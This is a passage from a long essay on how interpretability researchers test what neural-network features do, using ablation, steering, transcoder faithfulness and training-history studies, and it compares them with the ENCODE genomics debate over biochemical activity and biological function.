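They also ablated 20 random sets of nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly as the original nine. Accuracy stayed at 93.6 per cent on average. These controls come from the same dictionary and trained model.

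The chosen features did more damage than the controls in all 12 combinations of four tasks and three dictionary designs, though the difference was sometimes small. On a task that required copying a word from earlier in the prompt, one dictionary's chosen features lowered accuracy to 95.7 per cent, against 98.3 per cent for the controls. In the TopK dictionary, four of the five features chosen for copying were also among the nine chosen for applying rules, so the network seems to use some of the same mechanisms for both tasks.

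This is strong evidence that the model uses these features as a group. It doesn't show that each of the nine is necessary, or what they do. They might help the model find the right rule, but features that are active on nearly every prompt might just keep the model answering in the right format.

### Effects that change with the context

If a feature has a fixed meaning, we might expect removing it to have a similar effect wherever it is active. Hoang and colleagues tested this with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. For each text that activates a feature, they ran the rest of the model on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation, once with the feature and once without. Using the reconstruction both times prevents reconstruction errors from being mistaken for the feature's effect.

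They then measure the change in the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Let $v_i$ be the direction of this change in text $i$, scaled to length 1. The average similarity between the effects in $n$ texts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

If removing the feature lowers only the score for "France" in every text, $C$ is 1. If it does this in two texts but changes the score of an unrelated word in a third, only one of the three pairs of texts agrees, so $C$ is 1/3. Further tests check for looser patterns, such as effects that vary but stay within a few shared directions.

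The method classified features from the four prompt-based tasks and, separately, features an algorithm had selected for changing which country the model associates with a city. The table combines all three dictionary designs and leaves out features with too little data. A feature used in several tasks counts once per task.

| Effect of removing the feature | Prompt-based tasks | Cities and countries |
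|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| A few shared directions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Scattered | 74 | 2,589 |
| No pattern the method could classify | 159 | 5,960 |
| Other patterns | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Almost no feature had the same effect everywhere. Removing a feature for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" in another. These results come from one layer of one small model, with at most 64 texts per feature. The features that the method couldn't classify don't count as evidence either way.

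A feature with scattered effects can still have a function. A feature that helps the model copy a word has the same role in every prompt, but it should raise the logit for "apple" in one and "car" in another. Some of the features with scattered effects belonged to the sets whose removal ruined the model's accuracy. A short label such as "France" or "copying" can therefore correctly describe what a feature is for and still be a poor guide to the effects of changing it.

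### Checking labels by steering

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested Anthropic's claims about steering using an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a public dictionary of 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

The basic results held up. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. When the team amplified the feature, the model completed it with coffee, and suppressing the feature removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. Steering also worked with more abstract features, including one for regret and sadness that turned cheerful prompts into melancholy stories.

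Other labels were wrong. A feature in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin", apparently because both words contain the token "coff". When the team suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as being about Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals".

In the coffin example, automated interpretation gave the feature the wrong label, but the feature itself behaved consistently. It was active on "coff", and suppressing it removed words containing "coff". The intervention confirmed the connection between the feature and the output and helped correct the label.

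When features had similar labels, the labels were also a poor guide to how the features differed. In layer 18, the team found five features with labels about coffee or cafés. For each label, it chose ten matching terms and checked which feature responded most strongly to them. The feature with the matching label did so for only two of the five sets of terms. If several features carry overlapping information, ablating one may have little effect, for the same reason that deleting one of two redundant enhancers may do nothing.

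The effect of steering depended on its strength. Amplifying a tennis feature slightly changed the favourite sport the model named from baseball to soccer, and only stronger amplification produced tennis. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at a strength of 5 but a cup of tea at 6. These examples are weaker evidence against steering than they seem, because the model samples words with some randomness. A single completion can't show whether steering made soccer more likely in general or just moved the model to another common answer. Comparing the probability of "tennis" before and after steering would be more informative.

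Ronge and colleagues picked their examples to show that problems exist, so the examples don't provide a failure rate. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on steering for safety. They also cite Anthropic's own work on Claude 3 Sonnet, which found that the effect of ablating a feature correlated much better with the feature's attribution than with its activation.

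### Editing one name at a time

Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2's name task to compare SAE features with features built from known concepts. Earlier work had shown that three facts about each sentence matter to the circuit: which name is the answer, which name is repeated, and which comes first. To find a direction for "the answer is Mary", the researchers took a component's average activation over prompts where this was true and subtracted its average over all prompts:

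$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

The activation is approximately the overall average plus the directions for all three facts. The researchers called this a supervised dictionary because they supplied the concepts in advance, whereas an SAE has to learn its own.

They first tested whether each dictionary's reconstruction is sufficient for the task. GPT-2 normally gives the correct name a log-probability about 3.3 higher than the repeated name, making it about 27 times as likely ($e^{3.3}$). If the difference is 3.0 when the model runs on the reconstructions, the score is 3.0/3.3, or 91 per cent. To test whether the reconstruction is necessary, they kept only the average activation and whatever the reconstruction had missed. If the difference nearly disappears, what the reconstruction missed wasn't enough for the model to do the task.

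In another test, they edited one fact, for example by subtracting the direction for John and adding the direction for Mary. They counted the edit as a success if the model's next word was the same as the one it produced with an activation from a prompt that actually contained the new name.

This test can be too easy to pass. A dictionary might have a separate feature for every combination of the three facts, like the hypothetical "Paris in April" feature. Swapping one of these features for another could produce the right answer by overwriting the whole activation, so the researchers also measured how much of the activation each edit removed.

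SAEs of the original design, trained only on sentences from this task, passed the tests of sufficiency and necessity but were poor at editing. Newer designs, especially TopK, came close to the supervised dictionary, particularly when an algorithm chose the best features for each edit regardless of their meaning. A control dictionary with its decoder frozen at random values did much worse. So training an SAE can produce features that control part of a known circuit fairly precisely.

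SAEs trained on general text, like those used to produce the large catalogues, did worse on all of these tests. Makelov and colleagues suspect that the task's own sentences are better training data for it. They reported results for training on general text only with the original SAE design, so a newer design might have closed some of the gap.

### Whether forcing a feature shows normal use

When Templeton's team asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, it answered "Walk". After they set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum observed activation, it answered "Walk across the bridge". This shows that the feature can change the model's answer, but not that it normally affects advice about groceries, because it may never be that active, or active at all, when someone asks.

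A feature can steer a concept for which it is never active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found this in a toy network that represents 22 concepts in eight dimensions. A simpler network with one dimension might represent cooking as +1 and tennis as −1, which works as long as the two rarely occur together.

Suppose a dictionary has a feature with direction +1. When a text is about tennis with strength 2, the activation is −2, and the encoder's ReLU sets the feature's value to zero, so ablating the feature changes nothing. But subtracting the feature's direction from the activation will make the network act as if the text were about tennis. A common way of matching features to concepts ignores the sign of the direction, so it would count this feature as a perfect match for tennis.

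Bal found five such pairs of opposite concepts in the toy network. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 concepts had a closely matching feature that was never active when the concept was present, compared with 17 in a badly trained SAE. The same audit of a public GPT-2 dictionary looked for 83 concepts and found close matches for only seven, one of which was never active for its concept. That sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

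Following the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, Ronge and colleagues say that a part of a model represents a concept only if the part is active when the concept appears in the input and changing the part changes the concept's role in the output. The feature in the tennis example meets only the second condition.

In reporter assays, DNA that the cell normally keeps silent can switch on a gene, so a positive result does not show that the cell normally uses that DNA. For a similar reason, good evidence that a model normally uses a feature would come from ordinary text on which the feature is already active. Removing the feature should change the output in the way its label predicts, and by more than removing equally active features does. If removing it changes nothing, the model may still use the feature, because something else could have taken over.

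### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

Claims about circuits need a further check when researchers have replaced parts of the model. A transcoder learns to imitate a layer's outputs, but it may compute them differently from the layer. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), Chris Olah of Anthropic gives a simple example of a transcoder that learns the wrong method.

The original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one:

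$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The transcoder needs two features for each position in the list, one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. When trained on random inputs, it learns almost exactly these features. Olah then repeated one input many times in the training data. This input had 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to this input and produces the whole answer at once.

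The extra feature gives the right output, and the sparsity penalty favours it because it replaces three active features with one. The transcoder has memorised this input, whereas the original model treats it like any other.

Suppose the extra feature's activation is the sum of the first three inputs minus 2, or zero if that is negative, and the feature adds its activation to each of the first three outputs. For the repeated input, the activation is 3 − 2 = 1, which gives the correct answer of (1, 1, 1). If the second input falls to 0.5, the activation also falls to 0.5 and the feature contributes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but the correct answer is (1, 0.5, 1). Other features might make up the difference, but someone who looked at this feature alone would wrongly conclude that the first output depends on the second input.

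Olah reduced the problem by also training the transcoder to match how each output of the original changes when each input changes slightly. This removed the memorised feature in the toy model, though some of the other features were still slightly inaccurate. He describes the work as very preliminary. He sees reason for optimism about real models because a transcoder has to match the original after every step it replaces. Two sorting methods can produce the same sorted list in very different ways, but if their memory also matches after every step, they are probably the same method.

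Attribution graphs are built from transcoders, so they can have the same fault. In the Dallas example, researchers can suppress the Texas features in the original model and check whether Austin becomes less likely. But the model might still answer Austin through the more direct path from Dallas, even if it normally uses both paths. If Austin becomes less likely, this supports the claim that the model uses information about Texas but doesn't confirm every other connection in the graph.

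### Dictionaries for models of cells

Dictionaries of features from models of gene activity connect genomics with the study of neural networks. Researchers trained two such models, Geneformer and scGPT, on records of which genes are active in each of tens of millions of cells. Biologists have already catalogued what many genes do, so they can label features without relying on a language model's guesses.

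*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that 29 to 59 per cent of the features in these models, depending on the layer, matched known biological categories. The two catalogues together contain more than 107,000 features. But a test of whether features responded specifically to changes in particular genes gave a figure of only 6.2 per cent.

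In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed 120 well-labelled features from Geneformer, one at a time, and measured how features in later layers changed. The removals produced 52,116 substantial and consistent effects. For example, removing a DNA repair feature reduced the activity of a feature for the cell's response to DNA damage. Among the effects that linked two labelled features, 52.9 per cent linked features that shared at least one biological label.

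Kendiukhov considers the 52.9 per cent figure far above chance because there are thousands of possible labels. But a feature can have more than 100 of them. If two features each had 60 labels drawn at random from 5,000, they would share at least one about half the time. The figure therefore needs a control that shuffles the labels.

The figure also depended on the dictionary. With a dictionary trained on cells from several tissues, it rose to 68.8 per cent for the same leukaemia cells, and it was 68.5 per cent when the model processed cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung instead. The circuits' biological coherence therefore seems to come largely from how the dictionary divides up the model's activations.

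In a better-controlled comparison, Geneformer and scGPT shared 1,142 connections between biological processes, versus about 107 expected after shuffling the labels. This is good evidence that both models learned some of the same structure, but they might have learned which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control which.

Kendiukhov checked this against a CRISPRi experiment in which researchers had silenced 2,023 genes in leukaemia cells and measured how the activity of other genes changed. The effects between features yielded 282,250 testable predictions about pairs of genes. The predicted direction of change was right 56.4 per cent of the time, and the predicted and actual sizes of the changes were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.038).

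Even 56.4 per cent may overstate how much can be learned about gene control from the circuits. Kendiukhov compares it with a chance level of 50 per cent, but about 80 per cent of ablation effects in Geneformer were decreases. If 60 per cent of the changes in real cells were also decreases, random pairs would agree 56 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). In another test, 36 of 599 silenced genes had significantly more of their predicted targets among the genes that responded, but about 30 would do so by chance at the 5 per cent significance level.

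Ablating the features did change later layers, so these failures don't show that the models ignore them. The failures suggest that the models use information about which genes are active together but have learned little about which genes control others. Intervening on a network can provide good evidence about the network but almost none about the cells it was trained on.

Researchers who choose features by their labels can also miss the ones that matter most to the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models*, an overview of the same research programme, describes a later study that ablated all 4,065 active features in one layer of Geneformer instead of a few well-labelled ones. Of the 20 features with the most effects on later layers, eight had no biological label.

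## Evidence from a network's training history

Ablation and steering show what a part does in a finished network, but not why the part is there. Under the selected-effect sense of function, biologists answer that question for DNA by looking at evolutionary history. A network has a training history instead, and Naomi Saphra argues that researchers should study it before they call a part important.

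### Leftovers and side effects

In her essay for The Gradient, Saphra calls the habit of examining only the finished model "interpretability creationism." She compares the resulting explanations to just-so stories, such as how the leopard got his spots, which explain what a trait is for without investigating its origin. A structure might have been useful early in training and then lost its use, or it might be a side effect that was never useful. It might also depend on something that formed earlier, as a complex eye depends on light sensing.

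Trained language models could plausibly contain leftover parts, because they work differently early and late in training. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a study of small models whose predictions first resembled a table of word frequencies, then tables of two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences. A part that helped with word frequencies could remain after the model stopped relying on them.

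Ablating such a leftover might still do damage. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra points out that a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French may simply interact strongly with the rest of the network. For example, if one component adds 5 to a value and a later one subtracts 5, the pair achieves nothing, but removing either one throws the value off by 5. Doolittle gave a similar account of the spliceosome, in which the cell came to need proteins that had never made it work any better.

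Saphra accepts that causal claims need experimental interventions, and that researchers can establish some simple facts, such as when a neuron is active, from the finished model without its training history.

### Neurons that prefer one class of image

Her main example comes from networks that classify images. Many of their neurons respond mostly to one class, such as cats, and it is natural to assume that the network needs them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this preference with a selectivity index:

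$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for the others. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5.

Leavitt and Morcos then added a penalty on selectivity to the training loss, so the network had to learn with less of it. In one network, this raised accuracy on new images by more than 2 per cent. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 per cent. They also checked whether the networks had moved the selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons, but the penalty seems to have reduced selectivity in combinations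 too.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks learn class-selective neurons they don't need. They trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next few in the early and middle layers. Strongly penalizing selectivity from the start made the network significantly less accurate. When the penalty began after one to five epochs, accuracy was about the same as without it.

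"On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training" concludes that the class selectivity left at the end of training is a vestige of a brief period when it was useful. Its speculative explanation is that the layers initially work so simply that later ones can copy crude guesses about the class from earlier ones.

This is good evidence that the finished network doesn't need most of the selectivity in those layers. The evidence that it was needed at first is weaker. A mild penalty on selectivity made little difference even when applied from the start, and strongly encouraging selectivity in the first epochs didn't help either, so the first epoch may be a bad time for any strong interference. The conclusion doesn't apply to the last group of layers, where selective neurons stayed important throughout, as one would expect of layers that have to output a class.

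In the Quanta interview, Saphra says that networks perform better when researchers prevent selective neurons from developing. That was true of one network, but the strong penalty on selectivity made ResNet-50 perform worse. More accurately, selectivity is often unnecessary and sometimes harmful. "Vestigial" also describes the neurons' selectivity rather than the neurons themselves, which may still have other functions.

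### Attention to grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment on a language model, with a different result. The model, BERT, learns by predicting hidden words, and some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "The dog near the trees barks", such a head might connect "barks" to "dog".

This structure may have been a by-product, since its strength didn't correlate with the model's performance across training runs from different random starts. But it appeared suddenly at a consistent point in each run, and the model's scores on a grammar test rose immediately afterwards.

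The researchers then trained models with a loss term that either rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically related words. The table shows averages over three runs, after 100,000 training steps. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the grammar test.

| Attention to grammatical relations | Prediction error | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
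| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising the structure throughout training hurt the model, so the structure seems to be more than a by-product. But the model still scored well above chance without it, and Chen and colleagues accept that the model eventually learned other ways to handle some of the grammar. Besides stopping heads from specialising, the penalty discouraged strong attention to related words, which may have deprived the model of useful information.

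Briefly penalizing the structure slightly improved predictions, although the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think that the structure competes with another strategy, which the model learns sooner when the structure is suppressed. So a structure can be useful overall and still interfere with learning early in training.

### Features across snapshots

Each of these studies followed a structure that researchers had chosen in advance. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) instead followed whole dictionaries of features through the training of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 snapshots of each, saved between step 0 and step 143,000.

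The researchers trained a crosscoder, a single dictionary that takes the activations from all the snapshots as input at once. If they had trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each snapshot, they would have had to work out which features matched. For a given text, each feature has one activation shared by all the snapshots, but a different direction for each snapshot. If the feature contributes nothing at step 500, the sparsity penalty shrinks its direction for that step towards zero. The length of the direction therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at each step.

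Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random network before training, dipped and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000. The first pattern suggests that features like those Heap and colleagues found in random networks tend to fade during training.

Most features in the second group lasted for more than 60 per cent of the snapshots. Only 21 of the 32 snapshots come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed then would have to survive almost to the end to last that long. Features that formed later also tended to get higher complexity ratings from a language model, but the correlation was only 0.31.

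However, what counts as the same feature depends partly on the crosscoder. Most features pointed in almost unrelated directions before and after step 1,000, and the dictionary links the two directions because they are useful for describing the same texts. A feature can therefore persist in this sense even if the model later represents it quite differently.

Ge and colleagues also tested whether features mattered for simple tasks, such as choosing "are" in "The teachers near the desk are". Removing only tens of the dictionary's 98,304 features disrupted performance, and keeping only tens was enough to recover it. Features for plural nouns appeared earlier in training than features for phrases like "near the desk". Three of the features for these phrases alternated as the largest contributor, so the network kept the ability while the features it relied on most changed.

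Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar result for circuits in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. The general mechanism tends to stay the same across training snapshots while the neurons that carry it out change. They conclude that a claim about what a particular neuron does is often too specific to be a stable fact about how the network works.

Some researchers describe induction heads as a success story for the study of training. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace". These heads form just as models become better at learning from their prompts, which supports the idea that the heads contribute to that ability. But as a model memorises a task, it relies less on them for that task, so heads that matter at one stage of training may not matter later.

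Combining timing with ablation gives stronger evidence. Trott and a colleague studied how Pythia models distinguish the meaning of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from its meaning in "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, two attention heads began to attend to the informative word just as the model began to distinguish the meanings. Ablating such heads had no effect early in training, before the ability existed, but later it hurt performance more than ablating random heads did. In larger models the effect was only partial, because other heads did similar work.

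### How training differs from natural selection

Saphra acknowledges that training isn't literally evolution. In its simplest form, each step changes every weight $w$ in the network at once, according to how the loss $L$ would change if that weight changed slightly:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The derivative compares the network with slightly altered versions of itself, although there is normally just one network, so no variants compete or leave offspring. If a weight grew because larger values reduced the loss, then its effect on the loss helps explain why the weight is there, which is close to a selected effect.

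A more serious difference is that useless DNA accumulates mutations, whereas a useless weight stays the same. In the formula above, a weight with no effect on the loss has a derivative of zero, so it never changes. Biologists can treat slow change in DNA as a sign of function, but this test would not work for a network, because a weight that stays the same throughout training could be either essential or idle.

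Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes one millionth of a weight, an idle weight shrinks to 37 per cent of its original size after a million steps. A weight that stays large for long enough therefore probably has some effect on the loss that keeps it large. Training with weight decay is more like purifying selection, but it may end before the idle weights have faded. Weight decay would also gradually remove the pair of components that add and subtract 5, because shrinking both equally leaves the output unchanged.

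Training history has an advantage over evolutionary history because researchers can measure the loss directly. Nobody can find out how many offspring an early mammal would have had without a particular enhancer. But if developers have saved snapshots of a network, researchers can remove a part from each one and see how much the loss rises. With enough computing power, they can also repeat the training with one change, as Chen and colleagues did.

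### Whether training repairs a damaged part

The closest equivalent to a test for purifying selection in a network would be to damage a part, resume training on the original data, and see whether the part returns. For comparison, researchers would need to damage other parts of the same layer by the same amount. If training restored the part much more reliably than these controls, this would be good evidence that training maintains the part because of its effect on the loss.

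The opposite result would be harder to interpret. Suppose two parts contribute amounts $a$ and $b$ to an output that should equal 2, with a loss of $(a+b-2)^2$. Both start at 1, and then someone sets $a$ to 0. The loss has the same derivative with respect to each, so training raises them equally until $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1.5$. The network's output has fully recovered, but the damaged part has regained only half its original size, even though it supplied half the output before the damage.

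*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) comes close to this test. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a task that required a particular concept, removed the neurons that correlated most with the concept, and retrained the model until its performance recovered. They then looked for the neurons that had taken over the concept. This tests whether and where a concept comes back, rather than whether training maintains a particular part. Because the researchers chose the neurons by correlation and retrained the model on a specific task, the experiment also provides little evidence about why the original training produced those neurons.

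The BERT experiment also shows how the test could fail. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the grammatical structure briefly and then stopped, it developed sooner and more strongly than usual. After a longer suppression, its sudden rise never happened, apparently because the model had settled on the competing strategy. Those models did worse than normal ones, so a structure can be useful and still not return. (They suppressed it before it had formed, whereas the repair test would damage an existing part.)

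Networks can also compensate for damage without further training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often made up for some of the loss immediately. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. A repair test should therefore measure performance after the damage but before training resumes.

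Backups also make it risky to call a part vestigial because removing it has little effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested ways of finding the eight known backup heads in GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences with the right name. Ablating heads one at a time ranked a backup above another head only about 60 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. A method that also measured what changed after removing the circuit's three main heads ranked the backup higher 94 per cent of the time. But training may not have favoured even a working backup for its ability to act as one. Ordinary training never removes the main heads, so it is unclear how it would reward a head for being able to replace them.

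### When a feature represents something

Researchers often say that a feature "represents" a concept, and philosophers have argued for decades about what that requires. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) begins with a problem raised by Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "dog or badly lit horse". We can't use correlation to tell which, because the state correlates with both.

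On one influential view, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan, who helped develop the selected-effect account, based that function on the system's history. Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person produced by lightning striking a swamp, is a problem for this view. The copy behaves just like the original but has no evolutionary history, so its thoughts would at first be about nothing. Nicholas Shea allows such functions to come from learning too, so Swampman could acquire them by interacting with the world. On Shea's view, training could give a network's features real content.

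If randomly chosen weights happened to match a trained network's exactly, the two networks would give the same outputs and respond identically to every ablation. On a strictly historical account of representation, only the trained network's features would represent anything. But someone who wants to predict or control the network's behaviour could ignore this difference, because for that purpose training history matters only as evidence of what the parts do now.

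Many philosophers also require that the rest of the system use the state. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply this to claims about what language models believe. Researchers had trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that information counts as a belief only if it drives the model's behaviour in a way that fits its content. For example, if a model had an internal signal for whether Paris is in France, changing that signal should change its answers to questions about Paris. Later researchers added interventions to test for this.

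Williams and colleagues also distinguish a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. An ablation can show that the model uses the vehicle without establishing what it represents. Trott found that changing the sentence easily disrupted the attention heads for distinguishing meanings in small models, which suggests that some of them may simply attend to the previous word.

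Training history could help settle what a feature represents. The feature labelled "coffee" that was also active on "coffin" might represent coffee and respond to "coffin" by mistake, or it might correctly represent the shared token "coff". Researchers could ablate the feature in snapshots saved while it was forming and measure the loss separately on passages about coffee and about funerals. If the feature improved predictions only for coffee, its response to "coffin" would look like a mistake. If it improved both, "coff" would be the better label.

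## What the catalogues have been used for

Germain and colleagues defended ENCODE's catalogue as a list of hypotheses, which could be valuable even if most were wrong. Researchers have used the catalogue for more than a decade and tested some of its entries, so we can judge that defence by the results. Feature dictionaries have a shorter and more mixed record.

### From functional elements to candidates

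By 2020 the consortium was describing its entries more cautiously. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (Abascal, Acosta and colleagues, 2020) defined a functional element as a sequence that specifies a product, such as a protein, or has biochemical activities "with mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". In 2012 a reproducible biochemical signature had been enough for a sequence to count as functional. The 2020 paper also called the entries in its new registry "candidate" regulatory elements, the word ENCODE's guide had used in 2011.

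The registry also had stricter entry rules, and transcription alone was no longer enough. A candidate needed open chromatin and a strong signal from at least one of three other assays, two for histone marks and one for CTCF, a protein that helps fold chromatin into loops. If the two signals came from different samples, the entry was provisional. In 2020 the registry contained 926,535 human candidates covering 7.9 per cent of the genome, about a tenth of the share announced in 2012.

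The share of the genome covered by the earlier registry's candidates is close to the 8.2 per cent that Rands and colleagues estimated to be under constraint, but the match is a coincidence. *An expanded registry of candidate cis-regulatory elements* (2026) lists 2.37 million human candidates. If these are the same size on average as the earlier ones, they cover about 20 per cent of the genome. As in 2012, the total rose as researchers added data, though this time better software also contributed.

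The consortium tested 151 of its candidates by placing each beside a reporter gene in mouse embryos. In 67 cases the gene turned on in the predicted tissue. The success rate was 60 to 75 per cent for the candidates with the strongest signals and 20 to 27 per cent for the weakest tested. But even the weakest tested ranked around 3,000th on lists of roughly 100,000, so the experiment gives little information about the 97 per cent ranked lower.

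In a reporter assay on human cells, 44 per cent of candidates were active, compared with a background rate of 12 per cent. At least 36 per cent of these candidates must therefore be genuine, in the sense that they can drive a reporter gene, which is a respectable result for a list of candidates. This minimum, (0.44 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.12), assumes that the assay detected every genuine element, and the share is higher if it missed some.

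Researchers have tested more than 90 per cent of the human candidates in the latest registry with at least one functional assay, though many may have shown no activity. Some results also complicate the labels, since certain candidates boost a gene in one type of cell and silence it in another.

Publicity can still blur the distinction. UMass Chan Medical School's news item *Zhiping Weng and Jill Moore build registry of 2.37 million potential regulatory elements* (2026) describes the elements as "potential" and, in the same sentence, describes the registry as a map of the sequences that "control when and where genes are turned on and off".

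### Tracing a disease to a cell type

Geneticists look for the causes of common diseases by finding variants that occur more often in patients than in other people. Most of these variants lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. People also inherit neighbouring variants together, so a study usually finds a block of them without showing which one contributes to the disease.

The registry can shorten the list of variants, and knowing where an element is active helps more with this than having more elements in the registry. Suppose a block contains 50 variants. If the candidate elements cover 7.9 per cent of the genome, about four of the variants will fall in one by chance, and if they cover 20 per cent, about ten will. But if the disease affects the immune system, geneticists can consider only the candidates that are active in immune cells. If those cover 1 per cent of the genome, only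 half a variant is expected to fall in one by chance, so a match is much better evidence.

Geneticists can also use the catalogue to infer which types of cell a disease involves. If the variants associated with a disease fall unusually often in candidates active in one type of cell, that type is probably involved. The consortium built a web tool for this, using variants from 3,751 published studies.

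*Regulatory dissection of the severe COVID-19 risk locus introgressed by Neanderthals* used the registry as a filter. Some people have inherited a stretch of Neanderthal DNA that raises their risk of severe COVID-19. The researchers identified variants in it that changed the output of a reporter gene, then prioritized those inside registry candidates active in immune cells. They already had experimental evidence about each variant, so they didn't need the registry for that.

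The 2026 registry also helped identify *KLF1* as a gene that affects red blood cell traits. Biologists already knew that *KLF1* controls the development of red blood cells, so the finding is more credible but less surprising.

Even after finding the right element, geneticists need to know which gene it controls, which may not be the nearest one. *An encyclopedia of human enhancer-gene regulatory interactions* (2026) predicts more than 92 million links between enhancers and genes across 1,458 biological samples. The researchers checked their methods against about 10,000 pairs tested with CRISPR, roughly one for every 9,000 predicted links.

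*Perspectives on ENCODE* (Abascal, Acosta and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 2,000 publications from outside the consortium had used ENCODE data by 2020. Staff at the institute that funds the project checked that each one had used the data. The article also describes the functional annotation of ENCODE's elements as "still in its infancy".

The publication count shows that the data are popular, but we can't tell from it whether the money was well spent. In 2012 the Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen argued that projects like ENCODE draw resources away from smaller studies designed by individual laboratories. A shared map saves those laboratories from each making their own, but to settle the argument we would need to know what they would have discovered with the money.

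### Training models to predict the assays

ENCODE's data are also used to train AI models. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, takes up to a million bases of DNA and predicts the results of thousands of assays, including those for RNA, open chromatin and protein binding. Geneticists can run it on a sequence with and without a variant and compare the predictions, which is much faster than doing the experiment.

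A model like this can be accurate even if many of the sites it predicts are useless. An assay will detect binding at Graur's useless copy of TATAAA in every replicate, so a model that predicted only the useful binding would score worse. High accuracy is good evidence that the DNA sequence determines the activity, but not that the organism needs the activity.

ENCODE researchers pooled CRISPR screens that had perturbed 0.82 per cent of the genome and found 865 regions that affected a gene's activity or the growth of cells. About 97 per cent of these regions overlapped open chromatin, so a map of open chromatin is a good guide to where to look for them. But of the 53,197 candidate regulatory elements in ENCODE's registry that the screens had perturbed, only 4.8 per cent overlapped a region that had an effect.

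The screens surely missed some functions, because they measured only cell growth and the activity of 56 genes, in 14 types of cell. But even if the true share of candidates with an effect were five times what the screens found, about three quarters would still have none.

### Dictionaries against simpler methods

For some tasks, a feature dictionary has to compete with much cheaper methods. If researchers want to detect a concept they can already name, they can collect labelled examples and train a probe. A common kind, logistic regression, takes an activation $h$ and estimates the probability that the concept is present as

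$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training fits the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ to the labels. The probe's direction is therefore learned for that concept, whereas a dictionary's directions are learned to reconstruct activations.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes two large comparisons. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B and on the features a sparse autoencoder extracted from those activations. The features added no predictive power, even when labels were scarce or partly wrong, or when one answer was much more common than the other.

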